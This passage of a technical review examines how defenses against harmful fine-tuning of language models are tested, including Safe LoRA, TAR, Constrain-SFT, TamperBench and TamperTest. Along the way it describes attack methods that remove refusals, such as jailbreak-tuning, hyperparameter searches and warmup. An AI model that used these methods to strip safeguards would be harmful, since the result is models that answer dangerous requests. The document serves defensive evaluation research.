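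The two studies also measured harm differently. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, while the main measure in the later study was how many answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-1B, compliance often rose between the first epoch and the fifth while harmfulness fell.

Even the choice of harmful requests can reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on one of the four sets of requests and more harmful on another. A tester who used only the first set would conclude that there was no damage for a defense to prevent.

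### Safe LoRA at equal task accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same runs to retest Safe LoRA, which projects a finished LoRA update onto an estimated safety direction. Five epochs and four LoRA settings gave each method 20 checkpoints per model and dataset. They picked the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest for Safe LoRA. The Llama-8B results below show the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of harmful answers.

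| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 |
| Science10k | 48.07 / 5.11 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 67.73 / 3.29 |
| ARC | 76.35 / 5.11 | 85.60 / 6.51 | 85.60 / 5.17 | 82.78 / 1.75 |
| BoolQ | 72.00 / 5.11 | 90.81 / 7.78 | 90.69 / 10.02 | 90.44 / 7.11 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning with LoRA improved math accuracy by 22.5 points. The safest Safe LoRA checkpoint cut harmful answers from 6.93% to 2.50% but kept only 3.8 points of that gain, so a user could get nearly the same result by not fine-tuning. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint is a much better tradeoff, since it lost 0.7 points of accuracy and still cut harmful answers by more than half, to 3.18%.

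On Science10k, Safe LoRA's most accurate checkpoint was 4.1 points less accurate than LoRA's and almost twice as harmful. Its safest checkpoint reduced harmful answers by only 0.3 points and lost 6.3 points of accuracy. The researchers chose checkpoints separately for each method, so Safe LoRA's and LoRA's could come from different epochs or LoRA settings. This could explain how a method that removes part of an update produced a more harmful model. For example, Safe LoRA's most accurate checkpoint might come from an early epoch, when harm tends to be high.

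To compare two methods fairly, a tester can fix the accuracy that the user needs. Let h(a) be the lowest harmfulness among all of a method's checkpoints with task accuracy of at least a. The defense's benefit at that accuracy is then

h(a) without the defense − h(a) with the defense

On GSM8K, at an accuracy of 67.78%, h is 3.18% with Safe LoRA and at most 6.93% with LoRA alone. The 6.93% comes from LoRA's most accurate checkpoint, which reaches 68.46%. LoRA's h could be lower, because a slightly less accurate checkpoint might be safer and the published table doesn't include LoRA's safest one. Safe LoRA therefore lowers h by at most 3.75 points, or roughly 70 harmful answers out of 1,840. No Safe LoRA checkpoint reaches 68.46%, so the two methods can't be compared at that accuracy.

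If the user accepts a loss of up to one point of accuracy, Safe LoRA looks clearly helpful on GSM8K and slightly helpful on ARC and BoolQ. On Science10k, none of its checkpoints is accurate enough. Choosing the lowest of 20 harmfulness scores also favors checkpoints that scored low by chance, so a careful tester would choose the checkpoint using one set of harmful requests and report its score on another.

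The Qwen results suggest that the undefended runs weren't always well tuned. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA raised Qwen-8B's accuracy from 76.80% to 81.58% and lowered harmful answers from 7.03% to 5.86%. Qwen-4B also improved on both measures. Safe LoRA only edits a finished update, so it shouldn't normally improve task accuracy unless that update was too large. This is quite possible because the learning rate was fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and ordinary LoRA at a lower rate might have done as well. On Science10k, however, even Qwen-8B's safest Safe LoRA checkpoint gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (6.57% against 5.71%) and was almost ten points less accurate.

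Defenses need tuning as well, or a retest can underestimate them. *CSULoRA* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35, a value used in some published configurations, changed very few parts of the model and gave almost the same results as ordinary LoRA. A tester who copied that threshold and tuned only the undefended model would conclude that Safe LoRA has almost no effect.

### When the answers make no sense

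The most dramatic result in the Safe LoRA retest is mostly a measurement error. Llama Guard flagged 48.74% of Qwen-4B's answers as harmful after ordinary LoRA training on ARC, but as few as 4.48% with Safe LoRA, an apparent improvement of 44 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests, they found that many were also single letters. Llama Guard marked many of these as unsafe, probably because it had rarely seen such conversations in training. It also marked a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ as harmful for answering "FALSE" when asked for help destroying evidence of a murder. Safe LoRA kept the models able to write normal answers, which is a real improvement, but it improved the harmfulness score by making the answers more coherent rather than safer.

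Refusal lists have the same weakness. The letter "C" contains no apology or warning, so the measure Kim and colleagues used would count it as a successful attack. A grader that scores how useful an answer is to the asker would make the opposite error and count the broken model as safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside every harmfulness score. For Qwen-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness scores. Cao and colleagues instead gave their judge models a separate label for incoherent answers.

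However, testers can't discard every short answer, because even one word can be harmful. After Guan and colleagues trained a model on examples with one-word answers, it replied "Cocaine" when asked to recommend an addictive medicine.

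## Which settings to search and report in a test of a defense

Readers can judge how much a defense depends on the learning rate or training length only if its testers varied both and reported the results. Many papers don't do this.

### What papers disclose

Some papers leave out the settings, as Wei and colleagues did when they tested freezing individual weights. Others fully describe a single configuration, so readers can repeat the test but can't tell what would have happened at twice the learning rate. Others vary the settings in an appendix but take their headline scores from a single configuration.

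| Test | Learning rate | Length | Variation in rate or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing individual weights | Not stated | Not stated | None reported |
| TAR, attacks | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 steps by default, some 1,000 | Both |
| TAR, harmless fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 epochs | None |
| Constrain-SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the undefended attack | 6 steps shown for that attack | None in the main results |
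| Eight defenses compared in September 2026 | 10⁻⁵ | 20 epochs (2,000 steps) | None |
| TamperTest | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 steps | Attack settings, in an appendix |

Tamirisa and colleagues tested attacks on TAR much more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning. In their attacks, they varied the learning rate, schedule, optimizer, batch size and number of steps. To check that people could still fine-tune the protected model for ordinary purposes, they trained it on economics text at a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in their 1,000-step attack. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

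This shows that the model can learn something at a low learning rate, but not that the protection survives harmless training at a rate many users would choose. It also doesn't show that the model learns as much as an undefended one, because the comparison includes no undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that if a user's data contains hazardous material, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly.

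*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives training settings in its main text for an attack on an undefended model, but not for the runs defended with Constrain-SFT. The attack trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In the paper's main comparison, training on harmful examples raised this share to 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with Constrain-SFT. The paper puts the implementation details in an appendix and mentions further tests of how strong the constraint should be.

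There is a specific reason to want a sweep over training length here. Constrain-SFT multiplies the gradient for each token of a training answer by

weight = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the model's current probability for that token, p₀ is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the constraint. Qi, Panda and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The constraint slows change in the opening words a great deal, but the weight never reaches zero. More steps or a higher rate might still get past it.

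*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) reports its settings very well. It compares seven existing defenses with a new one that limits how many safety examples the model may get noticeably worse on during fine-tuning. The experiments covered three models, three tasks and three random seeds, and varied the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50%. But they all used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 20 epochs, so the rankings of the defenses apply only to that combination.

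### Start with the undefended model

A tester should first confirm that the starting model is reasonably safe. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the initial safety training raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that their moderation model judged harmful from 55.3% to 78.6%. Undefended fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with harmful examples then raised it to 91.0%, so a defense had only about 12 points of further damage to prevent.

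The tester next needs to find the learning rates at which the undefended model learns its task. For LoRA, a tester could try seven values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, each about three times the last. The useful range begins where task accuracy stops rising steeply. In the Antidote experiments, that happened at about 10⁻⁵, so a comparison in that setup should extend to at least that rate.

Each model needs its own search over learning rate and training length. With the fixed settings Entesari and Fazlyab used, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's math score from 17.0% to 63.3%, but raised the larger Qwen-3.5-9B's only from 25.0% to 30.0%, below the 38.0% it had scored before its safety training. With the Booster defense and the same fine-tuning settings, the 9B model reached 59.7%, so it could learn much more than the undefended run showed. That run was therefore a weak baseline for judging how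 much a defense reduces accuracy.

Differences in LoRA scaling may be part of the problem. Entesari and Fazlyab used α = 4 and a rank of 32, which multiplies the product BA by one-eighth. TamperBench sets α to twice the rank, which multiplies BA by two. The same two matrices would change the model 16 times as much under the TamperBench setting, so a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in one study is not directly comparable to 10⁻⁵ in the other.

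When an attack uses only harmful data, testers have to judge whether it works by how harmful it makes the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues checked their version of Booster with a LoRA attack that gave Llama-2-7B a harmfulness score of 0.18 without the defense and 0.03 with it. This is useful evidence that the code has an effect, but their full searches brought undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to average scores between 0.82 and 0.85, so the check is little help in judging how Booster would do against a serious attacker.

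The tester should start at the bottom of the useful range and raise the learning rate until the model's general capability collapses, which sets an upper limit for the search without guesswork. Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning, without limiting how much ability it could lose. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59% to 18%, which is probably too low for the model to be of much use to an attacker.

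The defended model may collapse at a different learning rate from the undefended one. If it collapses at a lower learning rate, the tester should try a gradual warmup before ending the search there, since warmup turned several failed attacks on TAR into successful ones.

### Vary length separately from learning rate

A higher learning rate and a longer run can both move the weights farther, but they don't always have the same effect. A grid can separate their effects, for example by combining five learning rates with runs of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps, all using the same pool of examples.

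Some cells in this grid have nearly the same summed learning rate. At a constant rate, 1,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵, 300 steps at 10⁻⁴ and 100 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ all sum to 0.03. If these runs do similar damage, the distance the weights move is a plausible explanation. If the longest run does much more damage, the number of examples processed may matter too. The tester can investigate this by repeating that run with a smaller pool of examples.

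Five long runs with saved checkpoints can cover all 20 combinations in the grid if the learning rate stays constant after a short, fixed warmup. The first 300 steps of a 3,000-step run are then identical to a separate 300-step run. This doesn't work with a schedule that decays toward zero, so the tester should also rerun the most damaging configurations with a decaying schedule.

### Give both models the same search

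The tester should search the same ranges of learning rate and training length for the defended and undefended models, with the same number of trials and the same selection rule. If the test represents an attacker, the tester selects the most harmful model that keeps enough of its ability. If it represents an honest user, the tester chooses settings and checkpoints by task accuracy and only then measures harm.

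Competing defenses also need a fair amount of tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab took the settings for existing defenses from the original papers where possible. For their own method, they tried nine combinations of settings on one of the tests in their main results. This probably gave them little advantage, since harmfulness varied only from 30% to 35% and they didn't choose the combination with the lowest. But a value that suited Llama-2 in an older paper may be a poor choice for Qwen-3.5, so the older defenses could have done better if their settings had been searched too.

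Hossain and colleagues offer a good procedure for tuning a defense. They first searched for the strongest attack on the undefended model, then tuned the defense against it, and finally searched again for attacks on the tuned defense. The last search is essential because a different attack may work better against a defense tuned to resist the first one. In five of six cases, the tuned defense also preserved more of the model's ability than the default version did.

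### Check whether doubling the budget changes the result

A tester should plot harmfulness and capability against the number of training steps, with the defended and undefended models on the same axes. The curves can show patterns that don't appear in the final scores, such as a delay or an early peak like the one with VAA on Qwen3.

The plot should continue until the curves level off. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against deliberately misleading inputs, recommends doubling the chosen number of attack iterations and checking whether the attack improves. If it does, the original attack was too short to measure the defense.

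The same check works for fine-tuning if "no change" means a change no larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds. If the learning rate decays during training, the tester should plan a new run of twice the length, because continuing the old one at a rate near zero would change the model little.

If doubling an attack's training steps once gives a result that favors the defense, it is worth doubling them again, because one doubling isn't conclusive. The attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran on TAR gave fairly consistent results up to 500 steps but not at 1,000. Doubling from 250 steps to 500 would have suggested that the attack had nothing more to gain, and doubling again would have shown otherwise.

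### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench automates much of this work. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the weights. The ninth, the embedding attack, optimizes numerical inputs to the model instead of changing its weights.

For each model and each fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials using Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising settings for later ones. The current search space is:

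| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three versions |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Batch size per processor | 16 |
| Epochs | 1 |
| Training examples | 1,350 |

The benchmark fixes the number of epochs at one for all eight fine-tuning attacks. An earlier version searched over one to three epochs for three of the attacks and up to 19 for harmless fine-tuning.

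Fixing the number of epochs at one is confusing because one pass through 1,350 examples at a batch size of 16 takes only 85 steps on a single processor. In the training software the paper used, a step limit normally overrides the number of epochs. In that case, the longest run makes about 12 passes through the data, which fits the paper's stated aim of including longer runs for models that learn slowly. If the epoch limit applied instead, the four longest settings would all stop at 85 steps. Reporting the number of steps each run completed would show which limit applied.

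After the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discard every model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its pre-attack value. From the rest, they choose the one with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT. Optuna optimizes only for harmfulness, so it may spend many trials on settings that damage the model too much to meet the capability limit. A search that also accounted for capability would use the 40 trials better.

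The limit is also relative to each model's starting point. TAR had already reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%, so a 10% drop is less than two percentage points. The test uses 560 questions, and at 18% accuracy the sampling error is about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of that error, but whether an attack qualifies could still depend on chance.

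### What TamperBench found

At least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 in each of the 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with built-in defenses. A form of jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning trains the model on harmful requests with added wording meant to get around its refusals, such as a claim that the answer is for educational use. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

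Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD each changed the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70.

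These results are strong evidence against the defenses, because a successful search is convincing even if it could have been better. The modest gains for TAR are harder to interpret because the search didn't include warmup, which the software supports and which had made earlier attacks on TAR more reliable. The choice of grader also matters. When Hossain and colleagues scored answers with a smaller, specially trained model, the released version of TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

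Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack on models of 7 to 8 billion weights with one fixed configuration, because each run took a lot of compute. The attack looked comparatively mild, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the attack itself and how much from the lack of a search over settings.

For harmless fine-tuning, the search picks whichever settings make the model most harmful, even when the data is ordinary text from books. An honest user has no reason to choose those settings, so the average score of 0.35 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user should expect.

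### TamperTest and the cost of a single number

TamperBench reports the most harmful configuration it finds. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, summarize the whole course of an attack instead. At each step t, they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is then integrated over the run. The published results lie between 0 and 1, so the integral was evidently divided by the number of steps to give an average.

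Testing the model throughout fine-tuning, rather than only at the end, gives a defense that holds for 400 steps a better score than one that fails after 50, even if the final models perform the same. Multiplying the safety and capability scores at each step also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one step and capable at another.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models with four attacks, each lasting 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They measured the models every 100 steps, using 100 questions from each test. Phi-3-mini ranked first with a score of 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321. TAR ranked last, with a score reported as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

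TAR's low score comes from an unusual combination of high average safety (0.917) and low average capability (0.144). Random guessing on the four-option biosecurity questions would get about 25% right, for a safety score of 0.75. TAR's model did much worse than that, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that even before any attack, TAR's model failed to provide the requested letter in 22% of its responses. A model that can't answer in the right format gets a high safety score on this measure regardless of what it knows.

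A single number can also make very different defenses look the same. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 for 500 steps. One has a safety score of 0.75 for the first half of the run and 0.30 for the second, while the other stays at 0.525 throughout. The product of capability and safety averages 0.315 for both. An attacker who ran all 500 steps would get much more hazardous knowledge from the first model, but an attacker who could run only 200 would get more from the second.

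The formula counts capability lost during an attack as a failure of the defense. This is appropriate for an honest user who wants a working model, but defenses such as CTRAP are designed to cause that loss, so they would score lower when they work as intended. The score also rises with the model's original ability, so comparing unrelated models such as Phi-3 and Llama is risky.

Even the comparison among Llama models is doubtful. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that latent adversarial training beat the undefended baseline, but the gap is only 0.005, and the baseline is Llama 3.1 while the defended model is based on Llama 3. With 100 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be chance. They report that scores stay stable under other attack settings, but readers would still learn more from the safety and capability curves than from the ranking.

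### How many trials are enough?

The number of trials can change a conclusion even when the defense does nothing. Suppose that 10% of the configurations in a search range break a defense. If a tester picks configurations independently and at random, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

Five trials find a successful attack 41% of the time, and 40 trials find one 98.5% of the time. The table shows how quickly the search gets harder as fewer configurations work.

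| Share of configurations that break the defense | 5 trials | 40 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 87% |

Suppose a tester runs 40 trials on an undefended model but only five on a defended one, and the defense has no effect. If 10% of configurations break each model, there is a 58% chance that the tester will break the undefended model but not the defended one. A paper could report that result as a successful defense.

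By the same calculation, a tester whose five random trials all fail can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of the configurations would have worked. After 40 failures, the limit falls to about 7%. These figures don't apply directly to Optuna, whose trials depend on one another. Its searches are usually more efficient than random ones, but they can concentrate on the wrong region.

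All these percentages depend on the range searched. If an attack works only at learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, random values drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ will land there a third of the time. Extending the lower limit to 10⁻⁹ would halve that share. The wider search would waste more trials on rates too low to have any effect, even though it would look more thorough.

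The highest of 40 harmfulness scores is partly due to luck, so the tester should repeat the configuration that produced it with new seeds and a new set of harmful requests, especially when the defended and undefended models have similar scores.

### The cost of searching, and what it can't prove

Running 40 trials of each of eight attacks on 21 models takes 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The earlier version of TamperBench reported that one embedding attack took about three hours on an A100 processor, roughly as long as a whole 40-trial search took then. Fine-tuning runs have since become longer, and Hossain and colleagues now estimate that an embedding attack takes as much compute as seven to eight of them. If an embedding attack still takes three hours, a 40-trial search takes about 16 hours, and all eight searches for one model take about 130.

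Many research groups can run the full search for one defense on one or two small models, but not for every combination of defense, model and task. For Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues reduced the search to 30 trials and only one or two attacks. Both models still reached harmfulness scores of at least 0.86, so the smaller search was enough to show that they were vulnerable.

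Stopping unpromising runs early, a common way to save computing time, is risky here because a defense may work by delaying the attack. Stopping slow runs after 100 steps might have discarded some of the attacks on TAR that later succeeded. It is safer to find the range of useful learning rates on the undefended model, run most of the trials within it, and run some outside it in case the defended model behaves differently.

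No finite search can prove a defense durable, because an attacker can always try a new optimizer, a better dataset or a schedule that nobody tested. This is a good reason to reject unqualified claims that a defense "prevents" harmful fine-tuning. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found new attacks that broke intermediate versions of it. They also acknowledge that the finished version was weaker against some learning rates that its training had not included.

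Searching is still useful, because a single successful attack can refute a claim that a defense works, and a wider search is more likely to find one. A search that finds no successful attack supports a claim only about the settings and budget it covered. That may be enough for honest users, who aren't looking for the one configuration that destroys the model's refusals, but it is much less reassuring for an open model that anyone can attack.

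### A reporting checklist

A paper that tests a defense should:

- state the peak learning rate, schedule, warmup, optimizer, completed steps, batch size, number of distinct examples and, for LoRA, the rank and α
- show that the undefended model was safe at the start and that it learned its task or, in an attack, became harmful
- give the range searched, the sampling method and the number of trials for each model, including failed runs
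- explain how the testers chose the reported configuration, and which model's ability they used to set the capability limit
- plot harmfulness and capability against steps for the defended and undefended models, at several learning rates
- report what happened when the testers doubled the number of steps
- include the loss on harmful answers for attacks that failed, and say whether the testers tried warmup
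- repeat the most important runs with new seeds and new test requests, and give the spread
- name the grader and report how many answers were incoherent
- limit the claim to what the test covered, for example "harmfulness stayed below 0.1 in 40 random trials, at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and up to 1,024 steps"
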